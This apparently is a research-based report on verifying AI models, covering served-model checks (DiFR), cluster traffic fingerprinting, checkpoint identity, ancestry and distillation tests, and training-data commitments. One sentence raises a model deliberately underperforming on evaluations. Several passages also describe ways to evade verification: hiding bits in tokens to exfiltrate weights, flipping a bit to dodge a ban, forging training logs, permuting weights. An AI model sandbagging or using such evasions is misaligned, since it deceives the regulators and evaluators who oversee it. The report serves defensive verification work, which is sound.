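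A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data used in it, could eventually replace the sealed cluster. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 3,000 sampled checks would take about 28 days on one chip, or less than seven hours on 100. However, these proofs use whole-number arithmetic and do not naturally reproduce the rounding errors of AI chips.

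### Why identical jobs give different outputs

AI chips round the result of each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

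Chips round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The order can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many users' requests the chip is processing together. These tiny differences occasionally change which token the model chooses, which can change the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 attempts, even though it always chose the most probable token.

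A verifier can either tolerate small differences or reproduce the original rounding exactly. For exact reproduction, the prover has to record the chip type, weights, software versions, how it divided the model between chips and how many requests it processed together. Only the number of requests processed together normally changes during inference. Cankaya has demonstrated exact replay in software for a model with 4 billion parameters, but did not optimise the demonstration for speed.

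### Checking that a served model is the declared one

Karvonen and colleagues allow small differences between the provider's and verifier's outputs, but use those differences as evidence. Language models usually choose tokens with some randomness, which a computer generates from a starting number called a seed. If the provider and verifier use the same seed, they should choose nearly all the same tokens. In the tests, more than 98% of tokens matched.

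Their main method, Token-DiFR, feeds the provider's whole answer through a trusted copy of the model. At each position, the model gives every possible token i a score ℓ_i. The sampling program adds a random number g_i, multiplied by a temperature T that sets how random the answer should be:

z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i

It then chooses the token with the highest z. If the provider chose token t, the verifier measures the gap

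δ = z_max − z_t

where z_max is the verifier's highest score. The gap is zero if both chose the same token, and usually small if only rounding separates them. The verifier caps extreme gaps, averages the rest over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs. Checking an existing answer is also cheaper than writing it again, because the model can process all its tokens at once.

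The researchers tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They measured performance by AUC, where 1 means perfect separation between honest and incorrect runs and 0.5 means chance. They considered only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches.

| Deviation from the declared set-up | Result |
|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits each | AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens |
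| Lower precision in the model's working memory of the conversation | Reliable detection typically needs 1,000–5,000 tokens |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, on the 30-billion-parameter model with a mixture of honest hardware | The standard score could not detect it reliably |

When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, it detected even the small temperature change within a few thousand tokens. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a verification regime would still need a second test.

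Karvonen and colleagues also tested Activation-DiFR, which compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations. It detected 4-bit compression with two tokens and does not need a shared seed. But it can only show that an answer is consistent with the declared model's calculations, so a cheat could produce the text some other way, run it through the declared model afterwards and pass.

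These methods are close to what a regulator would need to confirm that a company is serving an approved model, but the verifier must have the weights and know how the provider chooses tokens. The researchers did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. Their main tests included compression, wrong settings and simulated bugs. A model lightly retrained to remove a safeguard might choose nearly the same tokens on most prompts, so that case needs its own test.

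Users can already check whether a provider is running a publicly available model by requesting answers at temperature zero, which needs no shared seed. But a dishonest provider could run the correct model only for those requests.

### Fingerprinting all of a cluster's traffic

If a check tolerates small differences, a cheating prover can hide information in them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a prover could hide about 0.1 bits in each token without failing a check like DiFR. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity and that the prover controls every answer. Exact replay could close the channel.

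The paper proposes a gateway for all traffic between a datacentre and the outside world. The gateway would first remove other ways to hide data by overwriting unused or freely chosen fields in the packet headers and sending packets at fixed times. It would then hash the packets' contents. Some header fields have to be random for security. To prevent either side from controlling these values, the prover and verifier would each commit to a random number before revealing it, and the two numbers would be combined.

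The gateway does not need any chip that both sides trust. Each side brings its own processors and uses passive optical splitters to observe what the other's equipment sends. A splitter can be as simple as two fused glass fibres, which are much easier to inspect than a processor.

The paper reports calculations and notes that the complete design still needs testing on hardware. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the prover would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. That is less than 1% of the cost of such a datacentre, and more efficient packaging could greatly reduce the storage cost.

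Each hash also has to cover enough text that the verifier can't easily guess it. If it covered only one token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and see which one matched. The paper estimates that one specialised chip could guess a meaningful sequence of up to about seven tokens within a month, and recommends putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing many packets together.

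The gateway would stop the results of secret work from leaving over the network, but it would not stop the work itself. A prover could still do a large hidden calculation and send out a very short answer, perhaps by faking equipment failures. Preventing that requires power accounting or taps inside the cluster. Guards must also make sure the gateway is the only way for data to leave, including by radio or through the power lines.

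### The Amodo and Lucid pilots

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The pilot would test much of the full cycle on real hardware. Amodo is also working on packet hashing, power analysis and memory wipes, and has built a prototype that limits the bandwidth of individual server trays.

The power-sensor study by Gargiulo and Kulp used an H200 that Amodo hosted, so it provides some measured results from the company's hardware, but it did not test the taps or re-execution. *Fides*, an open-source test version of such a tap, cites a status report in which Amodo graded 17 engineering workstreams, most of which had not started or were not on track.

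Lucid Computing's testbed addresses a different weakness, which is that too few independent teams have tried to attack complete systems. Amodo says the testbed's red team has government funding. Amodo reports no detection or false-alarm rates for either pilot, so the pilots are not yet a reason to rate re-execution as ready.

### Built-in features or retrofitted devices

Baker and colleagues think features built into chips could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error, because they can observe a job directly. These features also need no separate network of taps and sensors. Confidential computing is therefore attractive to a domestic regulator that trusts the chipmaker, wherever the chips already support it.

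Rival states would have to trust a chip that one of them, or one of its companies, designed. Cankaya writes that researchers have hidden a malicious change in a chip by altering its chemical make-up, without adding circuits. He adds that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

Retrofitted devices can be simpler than features built into chips, and each side can supply its own. They could cover existing chips, but they need continuous guarding, correct wiring at every site, and every other route for data sealed off. Retrofits look more practical for an agreement between rivals in the next few years, though new chips should include better counters and attestation as a second source of evidence. But if both methods rely on the same Nvidia key or the same software, one flaw could defeat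 both.

### Conditions for including workloads in a regime

A regime can already rely on a claim that chips are off if inspectors can seal the racks and read the verifier's own power meters. The rule should state how much standby power is allowed and how many chips that much power could run.

Cloud providers can already use a classifier to check a customer's claim that its chips are doing only inference. A result that contradicts the claim is reason to investigate, but should not trigger a penalty on its own. If the chips' owner might cheat, the classifier's readings must come from protected counters or the verifier's own sensors. Before it is used this way, an independent team should test the classifier on a cluster of thousands of chips, with training disguised in new ways and realistic gaps between weight updates. If the regime uses bandwidth limits instead, it should cap the size of any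 group of chips connected by fast links and review the cap as training methods change.

To show that a cluster is serving only the declared model, the developer must first commit to the model's weights and disclose its sampling program to the verifier. Regulators could begin with random DiFR checks on cooperative companies, using trusted computers on the companies' premises. Before regulators rely on these checks to catch deliberate substitution, the checks should be tested with speculative decoding, frontier-size models and lightly retrained copies. The checks must also sample from all the cluster's traffic, because otherwise a company could show the verifier only answers from the declared model.

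Methods for checking that a cluster ran exactly the declared job are not ready for use in a treaty. A pilot would first have to complete the whole verification cycle under attack, reproduce outputs exactly and account for nearly all the chips' working time. For training, the verifier would also need to replay parts of the run from the developer's records. Until then, a treaty that needs this much certainty should require the chips to be switched off or limit how many can work together.

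## Model checkpoints: identity, ancestry and copies

To confirm that a company serves only its approved model, a verifier needs a record of that model. This is usually a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights. At two bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of the earlier example, a 400-billion-parameter model, takes up 800 gigabytes. Running the model also requires much smaller files that describe its structure and how it splits text into tokens. A registered checkpoint should include these files, because changing them can change the model's answers.

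### When two checkpoints are the same model

Suppose a developer has registered a checkpoint, and an inspector finds a slightly different one. Whether the two are "the same model" depends on what the inspector compares.

| How the second checkpoint differs | Same hash? | Inherited weights? | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit has flipped | No | Yes | Almost always the same |
| Someone has compressed the weights to 4 bits each | No | Yes | Slightly different |
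| Someone has fine-tuned it (trained it further on a small dataset) | No | Yes | Can differ greatly on whatever the new data covers |
| Someone has merged it with another model by averaging their weights | No | Yes, from both parents | A mixture |
| It is a new model, distilled from the original (trained on its outputs) | No | No, if it started from fresh weights | Similar on the tasks it copied |

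The hash changes in every row, so it identifies an exact file but is of little use for identifying families of models. It also changes if someone saves the same weights in another file format, so a registry should specify a standard format.

Hash checks suit a rule that lets a datacentre run only models on an approved list, because any altered copy has the wrong hash and fails. But if a rule bans a particular model, changing a single bit is enough to evade the check. Bans, and duties that pass from a model to its descendants, therefore need a test of ancestry.

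Legislators also have to decide whether a distilled model counts as a descendant of its teacher. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) and *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) both treat the two as unrelated, because the distilled model inherits none of the teacher's weights. That makes sense for tracing files, but a rule about dangerous capabilities might still need to cover distilled models, since they can learn those capabilities from their teachers.

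"Model family" is ambiguous too. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B belong to one commercial series and share a design and training process, but neither descends from the other. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared more than 110 pairs of public models and found that earlier weight-based tests identified models with a common base but could not reliably distinguish members of a series from unrelated models. A law that uses "family" should specify whether it includes models in the same series that do not descend from one another.

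### Signing and registering a checkpoint

A hash identifies a file but not its maker, so developers can sign the hash. Under the model-signing standard of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, developers list the hashes of all a model's files and sign the list, which lets a user detect a changed or missing file. They can sign with their own key or through Sigstore, a free service that checks the signer's online identity, issues a certificate that lasts only minutes and records the signature in a public log. With Sigstore, developers have no long-term key to lose. Another open standard, in-toto, lets developers sign statements about how they produced a file and tie them to that file's hash.

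*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that uses these tools to decide which models an organisation lets into its systems. The developer signs claims about the model's training, such as the versions of its data and code, and about its release, such as whether the download contains executable code. The gate checks the signatures and file formats, scans for malware, then admits, quarantines or blocks the model. In the paper's worked example, a team downloads an unsigned checkpoint in a format that can run hidden code when someone opens it. The gate quarantines the checkpoint and records what is missing.

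Tan and colleagues present a design and a test plan, but no measurements yet. They intend to measure the delay for each model, the share of attack steps that trigger a rule, and false alarms on harmless files. They acknowledge that the gate may miss a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when a rare trigger activates it. A signature, like a commitment, does not show that a training record is accurate, so a verifier still needs evidence about the data pipeline.

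A regulator's registry could store each model's hash, developer, date, parent and test results without holding any weights. Treaty members would also need to know that they were all seeing the same registry. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the operator of a log can show conflicting histories to different readers, and that detecting this requires someone other than the operator, unless the log runs inside a trusted execution environment. Readers can compare what they see, or independent witnesses can check the log. Treaty members could exchange a hash of the whole registry every day.

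### Testing ancestry from the weights

A registry entry that names a parent model is only as reliable as the developer who supplied it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, list no parent. It also describes a July 2025 dispute in which an anonymous group alleged that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group's evidence was a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the two models' weights, compared with roughly 0.3–0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied the allegation, and no neutral party was able to rerun the analysis.

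A regulator would want a test with a known error rate. Zhu and colleagues built one from the fact that the order of a model's hidden units is arbitrary. Each layer has thousands of these units, which are small groups of weights that work in parallel. Training starts from random weights, so a unit that ends up in position 12 could just as easily have ended up in position 3,000. Further training changes the units but leaves them in their places. The test has three steps:

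1. For one layer, pair each unit in model A with a unit in model B so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall.
2. Measure how closely the positions of the paired units agree.
3. Calculate how likely that agreement would be if the order were random, then combine the results from all layers.

If a layer had only 10 units, an independent model would have a 1 in 3.6 million chance of matching every position. The test gives a p-value, the probability of agreement at least this strong between independent models. This p-value is exact whatever data the developers used, provided the training method treats all units alike, as standard methods do.

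Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same seven-billion-parameter architecture. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for a computer's usual number format to represent. One descendant, Llemma, was trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used for its ancestor, Llama 2. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) also reports that a fingerprint left by the random starting weights still identified a model's descendants after further training on children's stories or code.

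An owner can defeat the exact test by rearranging the weights in a way that leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore made a second version that compares how the units respond to the same text, and it also works across different architectures. It gave near-zero p-values for every related pair and apparently random ones for the 141 unrelated pairs. It still detected the relationship after the researchers retrained a layer from scratch. Unlike the first version, it does not give exact p-values.

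Thakur and Khoury instead remove the structure that all trained models share and compare what is left. Reordering the units does not affect their score. On 45 pairs of small models with about 30 million parameters each, it separated every fine-tuned, compressed or pruned descendant (pruning deletes some of the weights) from independent and distilled models. The method requires the two checkpoints to have the same number of layers and the same width. The score can show that they share an ancestor but not which came first, so a regulator would need dated registry entries to establish that.

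Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool for screening large numbers of public models. It reads 100–300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and gives a result in about two minutes. It identified the correct parent for all 13 models in its main test and produced no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. However, zero errors in 107 trials is compatible with a false-alarm rate of almost 3%. Hugging Face hosts about 2.9 million models, so comparing all of them with one banned model would produce about 2,900 false alarms even at a rate of 0.1%. A regulator could use the quick tool to find possible matches and the exact test to confirm them.

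The tool also works on compressed and merged models. A 4-bit copy of a Mistral model had a similarity of 0.998 with the original, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. A merged model is roughly a weighted average of its parents, so the tool can solve for the proportions, but it needs a list of candidate parents. The creator of one merged model, Monarch-7B, had published proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, and the tool recovered 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%.

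The tool failed on SOLAR-10.7B, whose developer had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. Its output showed no match and listed the difference in layers. A "no match" result from a tool like this is therefore weak evidence that a model is independent.

### Testing ancestry with queries alone

If a suspect model is available only as an online service, the verifier can send it text but cannot examine its weights. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, test ancestry using the order of the training data. A model retains text from late in its training slightly better than earlier text, and its descendants inherit this pattern. Developers usually shuffle their data, so an independently trained model should not reflect the same order.

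The original developer picks random passages from its training data and measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one. Some passages are easier to predict than others, so the developer adjusts for this with an unrelated reference model. The developer then tests whether the adjusted probabilities tend to be higher for passages from later in training.

The effect is tiny, with correlations typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but the developer can use a very large sample. With a million passages, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 would be ten times the usual noise.

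Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models with published training data. All but six gave p-values of about 10^-8 or less. The three Pythia models with the weakest results were not clearly detected, but they had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text. Training on another 2.3 trillion tokens weakened the signal. The test still gave a p-value below 10^-4, but it needed 256 million tokens of queries.

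Most companies keep their training data secret, which is the main obstacle to using this test in a verification regime. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. A developer could commit to that order when it registers the model and reveal it only if a dispute arises.

Comparing two models' answers is simpler but less reliable. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) used 3,000 prompts per model. Its test found 80–90% of the real parent–child links, and 90–95% of the links it reported were real. Adding more prompts made the reported links less reliable, because the test also detected similarities between unrelated models. *TokenPrint* (2026) also compares outputs, using 250 passes through each model, and suggests using the results to choose pairs for closer testing. Regulators could sensibly limit their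 use of output comparisons to the same purpose.

### Detecting distillation

A distilled model may share no weights with its teacher, so a verifier has to look for the teacher's influence in how the model behaves. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained 50 small models on a teacher's worked solutions and another 50 on reference answers from other sources. They measured which group a suspect model resembled. At a significance level of 2%, the test flagged every distilled suspect and no independent model.

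With 50 comparison models, the p-value cannot go below 1/(50 + 1), or about 2%. Reaching 1 in 10,000 would take 9,999 comparison models, which would be very expensive for a large model. Chen and Du also assumed that the auditor knew some of the questions used to train the suspect model and could imitate the suspect's training procedure.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspect model with an earlier version of it. If the newer version predicts one candidate teacher's answers much better than the older version did, that teacher probably contributed to its training. The method identified the right teacher almost every time when that teacher was among the candidates.

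Deciding whether any of the candidates was the teacher was harder. Accuracy was 83% for new students of teachers that the researchers had used to calibrate the test, but only 61% for new teachers, where guessing would give 50%. The method also failed to identify DeepSeek-R1 as a teacher when the researchers used its final answers without its reasoning. Many commercial services hide their models' reasoning, so an outside auditor would often face this problem.

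Developers can make distillation easier to detect by watermarking their models, which means adding a statistical pattern to a model's choice of words. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) found that a watermark carried over to students, the models distilled from a watermarked teacher. The test detected it in 79–81% of the students' texts, compared with about 1.4% of texts from students of an unmarked teacher. This could give a regulator good grounds to ask for training records, but only if the teacher was watermarked before the distillation.

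### Why nobody can prove that no other copy exists

Because copying leaves the original unchanged, an inspector cannot tell from a checkpoint how many copies exist. Copying is also fast. A one-terabyte checkpoint contains 8 × 10^12 bits, so over a connection of 10 gigabits per second it takes

8 × 10^12 / 10^10 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

A developer can instead support a claim about custody, such as "since their creation, these weights have been unencrypted only inside the listed machines". This would require several controls:

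1. **Encryption from the start.** The training cluster encrypts every checkpoint before storing it. Developers save checkpoints throughout training so that they can restart after a failure. A 42-day run that saved one every hour would produce about 1,000, and the last few would be almost as capable as the finished model.
2. **Protected keys.** Secure hardware holds the decryption key, and no single employee can authorise its use.
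3. **Attested release.** The hardware releases the key only to approved software in a trusted execution environment.
4. **Restricted exits.** The operator limits outgoing network traffic, blocks unused ports and destroys old drives under supervision.
5. **Tamper-evident logs.** The system records each use of the key and regularly sends the verifier a hash of the log.

Shiina and colleagues built a system, using an Nvidia H100, that releases the keys to users' stored conversations only to software that has passed attestation. A similar system could protect the key to a model's weights, but they did not test that use.

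Limiting network traffic makes copying a checkpoint out take longer. If the storage servers could send out only one megabit per second, a one-terabyte checkpoint would take 93 days to transfer. This limit would suit a vault or a research cluster, but a service with millions of users has to send out much more text than that.

Custody controls make theft harder and more likely to leave a trace. But while inspectors can recover a stolen chip and put it back on the register, recovering a stolen checkpoint achieves little if the thief has already copied it. Ancestry tests can help identify a leaked model after it surfaces. Zhu and colleagues used such a test to confirm that Miqu-70B, a model leaked from the French developer Mistral, descended from Llama 2.

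Openly released weights cannot be kept in custody, because the developer has given everyone permission to copy them and cannot recall the copies. The short-lived US export control on model weights exempted published models. A regime cannot establish who has a copy of an open model, but it can still verify the model's identity and ancestry when it finds one, and can monitor chips for large-scale use.

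### Binding a test result to a checkpoint

A safety report usually gives the name of a model, and its readers have to trust that the evaluators tested the version the company went on to deploy. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, tie the result to an exact file by running the test in a trusted execution environment, or enclave:

1. The enclave starts up and attests to the software it is running.
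2. The developer sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
3. The enclave runs the test.
4. It publishes a signed statement with the score and the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions.

Anyone can later compare the hash in the statement with the one in the registry. (Whether the company's service is running that checkpoint is a separate claim about its workloads.)

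The prototype tested Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on three benchmarks with 500 prompts each. It ran on CPUs because its enclaves did not support GPUs.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed model on CPUs, in an enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Compressed model on CPUs, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Uncompressed model on a GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

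The enclave a little more than doubled the cost, and most of the remaining gap came from using CPUs. Time is a bigger problem than money, since a test of 10 million tokens would cost $580 in the enclave but take about 63 days on one machine. Schnabl and colleagues expect that using GPUs with confidential computing could reduce the overhead to about five times. A frontier model would also need an enclave that covers many linked GPUs, which is also an obstacle to attesting large workloads.

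Compression again raises the question of whether two checkpoints count as the same model. On a general-knowledge benchmark, the compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly and the original 58.9%, although part of the gap came from answers that the scoring program could not read. The enclave can attest that it produced the compressed file from the original, but this does not make the two models' scores interchangeable, so evaluators should test the version that the company will deploy.

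The parties also have to trust the enclave's manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on one it trusts. But a flaw in any one enclave could expose the weights and the questions.

Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust a manufacturer. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) warn in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that people often confuse zero-knowledge proofs with succinct proofs, which are short but do not necessarily keep the inputs secret. A proof about a secret model has to be zero-knowledge and should preferably be succinct. Proving the answers to 500 multiple-choice questions would take between four and five days on one Nvidia A100, at the speed given earlier of 803 seconds for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Proving long written answers, or answers from a frontier model,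 would take far more computing.

Even a perfect proof would show only that a particular file produced a particular score on a particular test. Baker and colleagues point out that someone still has to work out whether scoring below a set limit addresses the risk. The test might miss a dangerous ability, or the model might deliberately perform badly. If a model gives no harmful answers to 500 prompts, its true rate could be as high as 0.6%, even assuming the prompts resemble real use. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would produce 6,000 harmful answers daily. The company could also connect the model to new tools or give it different instructions, either of which can change its behaviour without changing its hash.

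### Conditions for including checkpoints in a regime

Regulators can already use hashes and signatures for rules that list approved models. These rules should specify a standard file format, cover every file that affects the model's output and state how to replace a signature algorithm that fails. Several independent parties should keep copies of the registry of approved models. A ban on a model and its descendants also needs ancestry tests.

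When the verifier has both models' weights, a strong match between them is already enough evidence of shared ancestry to open an investigation and demand training records. Before a match alone can lead to a penalty, an independent team should test the matching method on frontier-size models that someone has tried to disguise, and publish the method's false-alarm rate. The law should say how much fine-tuning, merging or distillation brings a new model under the old one's obligations. To support query-based tests, developers should commit to the order of a sample of their training data when they register a model. For now, investigators should use distillation tests only to find leads.

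**Copies.** A verification regime should not depend on a claim that a checkpoint has no other copies. It can require custody controls for every checkpoint from its creation, and pay an independent team to try to steal a decoy. It also needs a plan for a real theft, including a deadline for reporting it and a way to watch for large-scale use of the stolen model.

Enclaves can already link the results of property tests to specific small models, if the parties trust the hardware. The regime should wait to use enclaves for frontier models until an independent team has attacked one that spans enough GPUs to run such a model. The signed statement should record the model's hash, tools, instructions and settings, and the rule should list the changes that require a new test.

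## Data pipelines: what went into a model

A registry can tie a checkpoint to its developer and its parent model, but a model's weights contain no list of the documents it was trained on. If a rule forbids training on instructions for making pathogens, or requires developers to pay for the novels they use, the verifier needs evidence about the data pipeline.

### A process rather than a file

Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model starts with 60 trillion tokens of web pages, books and code, and will train on 15 trillion. The pipeline might run like this:

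1. **Filtering.** Programs discard spam, duplicates, private information and text on banned subjects.
2. **Generation.** An existing model writes synthetic text, such as worked solutions to maths problems, and the developer keeps the best of it.
3. **Mixing and ordering.** The developer decides how much of each source to use and shuffles the result into batches. With 15 million tokens in each batch, the run consists of a million updates to the weights.
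4. **Reinforcement learning.** The model attempts tasks in an environment, which is a program that sets a problem and scores the result. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

An inspector with only the original 60 trillion tokens can't tell what the filters removed, and one with only the final 15 trillion can't tell which model wrote the synthetic part or whether the developer trained on every batch.

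In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts at tasks, which depend on its weights at the time, so nobody can list them before training starts. A full declaration therefore has to cover the sources, the filtering code, the models that wrote synthetic text, the environments and their scoring programs, the random seeds, and a record of each batch as training reaches it. It also has to cover the starting weights, because a model trained from an existing one starts with whatever that model learned.

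Even the first stage needs its own evidence. Allen and colleagues describe "oracles", which can prove that a program fetched data from a particular website, but not that the website's contents are correct.

### Three claims about data

| Claim | A rule it could support | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Training used this data | Payment for each licensed book; mandatory safety examples | The developer listed the data but skipped it |
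| Training did not use this data | A ban on pathogen data; keeping test questions out of training | The data appears anywhere in the run |
| Training used nothing undeclared | A treaty that relies on complete training records | Any update drew on something outside the declaration |

A developer can prove that training used a particular document without disclosing the rest of its data, by showing that one batch contained the document and that training used the batch. To prove that training did not use a document, the developer has to show both that the declared data doesn't contain it and that training used no undeclared data. A search of the declared data can only establish the first, since the developer could have trained on the document without declaring it.

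The rule also has to define "this data". A ban on a virology paper might or might not cover a translation, a paraphrase, or synthetic text from a model trained on the paper. Automated checks are much better at finding exact copies than any of these.

### Committing to a billion documents

The developer could commit to its dataset by publishing one hash of the whole collection, but proving that it contained a particular document would then mean revealing everything. A Merkle tree avoids this:

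1. The developer hashes every document.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which halves the number of hashes.
3. It repeats this until one hash, the root, remains, and publishes the root.

A billion documents need 30 rounds of pairing, because 2^30 is about 1.07 billion. To prove later that a document is in the tree, the developer reveals it along with the 30 hashes needed to reach the root, one per round. The verifier combines them in order and compares the result with the published root. At 32 bytes each, the 30 hashes total 960 bytes.

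If the developer sorts the tree by hash, it can also prove that a document is absent by revealing the two neighbouring entries that the document's hash would fall between. The verifier must first confirm that the whole tree is sorted. The proof rules out only exact copies of the document.

Commitments like this take little enough computation to require now. At four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens take up 60 terabytes, and a machine hashing one gigabyte per second could process them in about 17 hours. But the root only fixes a list of data, so the developer could still commit to a clean dataset and train on another, or train on the clean one and add a few undeclared batches.

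### Why the weights cannot settle the question

A verifier might hope to check the list against the finished model, but different data can produce identical weights. Consider a model with a single weight w that learns to predict a number x. If its error is (w − x)²/2, one training update with step size η changes the weight to

w_new = w − η × (w − x̄)

where x̄ is the average of the numbers in the batch. A batch containing 1 and 3 has the same average as a batch containing 2 and 2, so both give exactly the same new weight. Nobody could work out from the weight which batch the developer used.

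A dishonest developer that trained a model on banned text would have a strong reason to look for harmless-looking batches that lead to the same weights, and to report those instead. Training averages the effects of the examples in each batch, so different batches could in principle produce the same update, but for a large model a substitute batch would have to match billions of averages at once. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, thought it plausible that finding a second legitimate-looking history for the same weights would be very hard, but left a proof to future work.

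### Replaying parts of a training run

The alternative is to check the training as well as the result. Repeating the whole run would double its cost, so most proposals replay a sample. Jia and colleagues introduced the best-known version, proof-of-learning, in 2021, to let developers prove that they had trained a model themselves. As Shavit describes it, the developer saves checkpoints throughout training, along with the batches and settings used between them. The verifier confirms that the starting weights look random, picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the training between them. If W is the checkpoint the developer saved at the end of a segment and W′ is the verifier's result, the segment passes when

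‖W − W′‖ < ε

The left-hand side is the distance between the two sets of weights, and ε is a tolerance for rounding differences. Because of this tolerance, a forger doesn't have to match the weights exactly. Later researchers constructed false logs that passed the check, and Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) note in *SciCheck* that making such logs can take fewer resources than honest training.

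One remedy is to make the calculations exactly repeatable, so that the check needs no tolerance. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that this slowed training of a seven-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6–8.2%. Some ways of splitting a model across chips are much harder to make repeatable.

Shavit adapted proof-of-learning for regulators in 2023. The developer would keep a "training transcript" containing the settings, the ordered data and the intermediate checkpoints, and the chips would save hashes of the weights in their memory at random times. For any hash an inspector found, the developer would have to produce a transcript that led to those weights. This is harder than the problem Jia and colleagues addressed, in which the potential forger was an outsider who had only the finished model and the unordered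 data. A regulator faces a developer who knows the true history and might spend more on a forgery than on the training.

Shavit's most useful suggestion is to have the developer commit to its settings and batches before training starts. The developer doesn't yet know what weights the run will produce, so it can't work backwards from them to a false history. It could do so if it had already done the run in secret on other chips, so the method still needs compute accounting. Shavit noted that the method does not obviously extend to reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist when training starts. One partial answer is to commit to the environments at the start and to each batch of attempts just before the update that uses it.

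In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud looked for traces of training data in model checkpoints. According to *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the method relies on a language model briefly doing unusually well on text it has just trained on. A checkpoint should therefore do unusually well on the batches that the developer says came just before it. The test is fairly quick, but it rarely detects extra data, because the declared batches leave traces whether or not the developer added others.

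Baker and colleagues still listed the detection of data and code designed to fool partial replay as an open problem in July 2025.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's system, published in September 2026, makes a record of every update and replays a random sample of them during training. For each update, it works as follows:

1. The software records fingerprints of the current weights, of the batch, and of the optimizer state, which is the set of running averages that the training algorithm keeps.
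2. The developer's chips perform the update, and the software records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. A hash of the record so far determines whether to replay the update. In the main tests, this happened for 1% of updates.
4. For a replay, the software restores the earlier state, runs the declared training program on the declared batch and compares the results.
5. The software signs the record and links it to the previous one, so that anyone who later removes or edits an entry breaks the chain.

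The developer commits to the results of its updates before it learns which ones the software will replay, so it can't cheat only on the ones that won't be replayed.

Storing a full checkpoint at every update would be far too slow, so Liu and Sharma multiply each weight matrix by a narrow matrix of fixed random directions and fingerprint the much smaller product, which they call a sketch. If the narrow matrix has l columns, changing a row of weights without changing the sketch requires altering at least l + 1 weights in that row. The verifier can later calculate the sketch of a released checkpoint and look for a match in the record, which would connect the model to the run.

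The record also contains hashes of every short run of tokens in each batch. Someone who has a passage can compute its hashes and search the record for them to see whether the declared data included the passage word for word. Liu and Sharma have set up a public leaderboard that compares these hashes with known collections of text.

The system was tested on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On the largest, trained across two GPUs, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. With a 19% increase, the 42-day run in the earlier example would take 50 days. The system almost always detected data that had been added, removed or substituted in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model.

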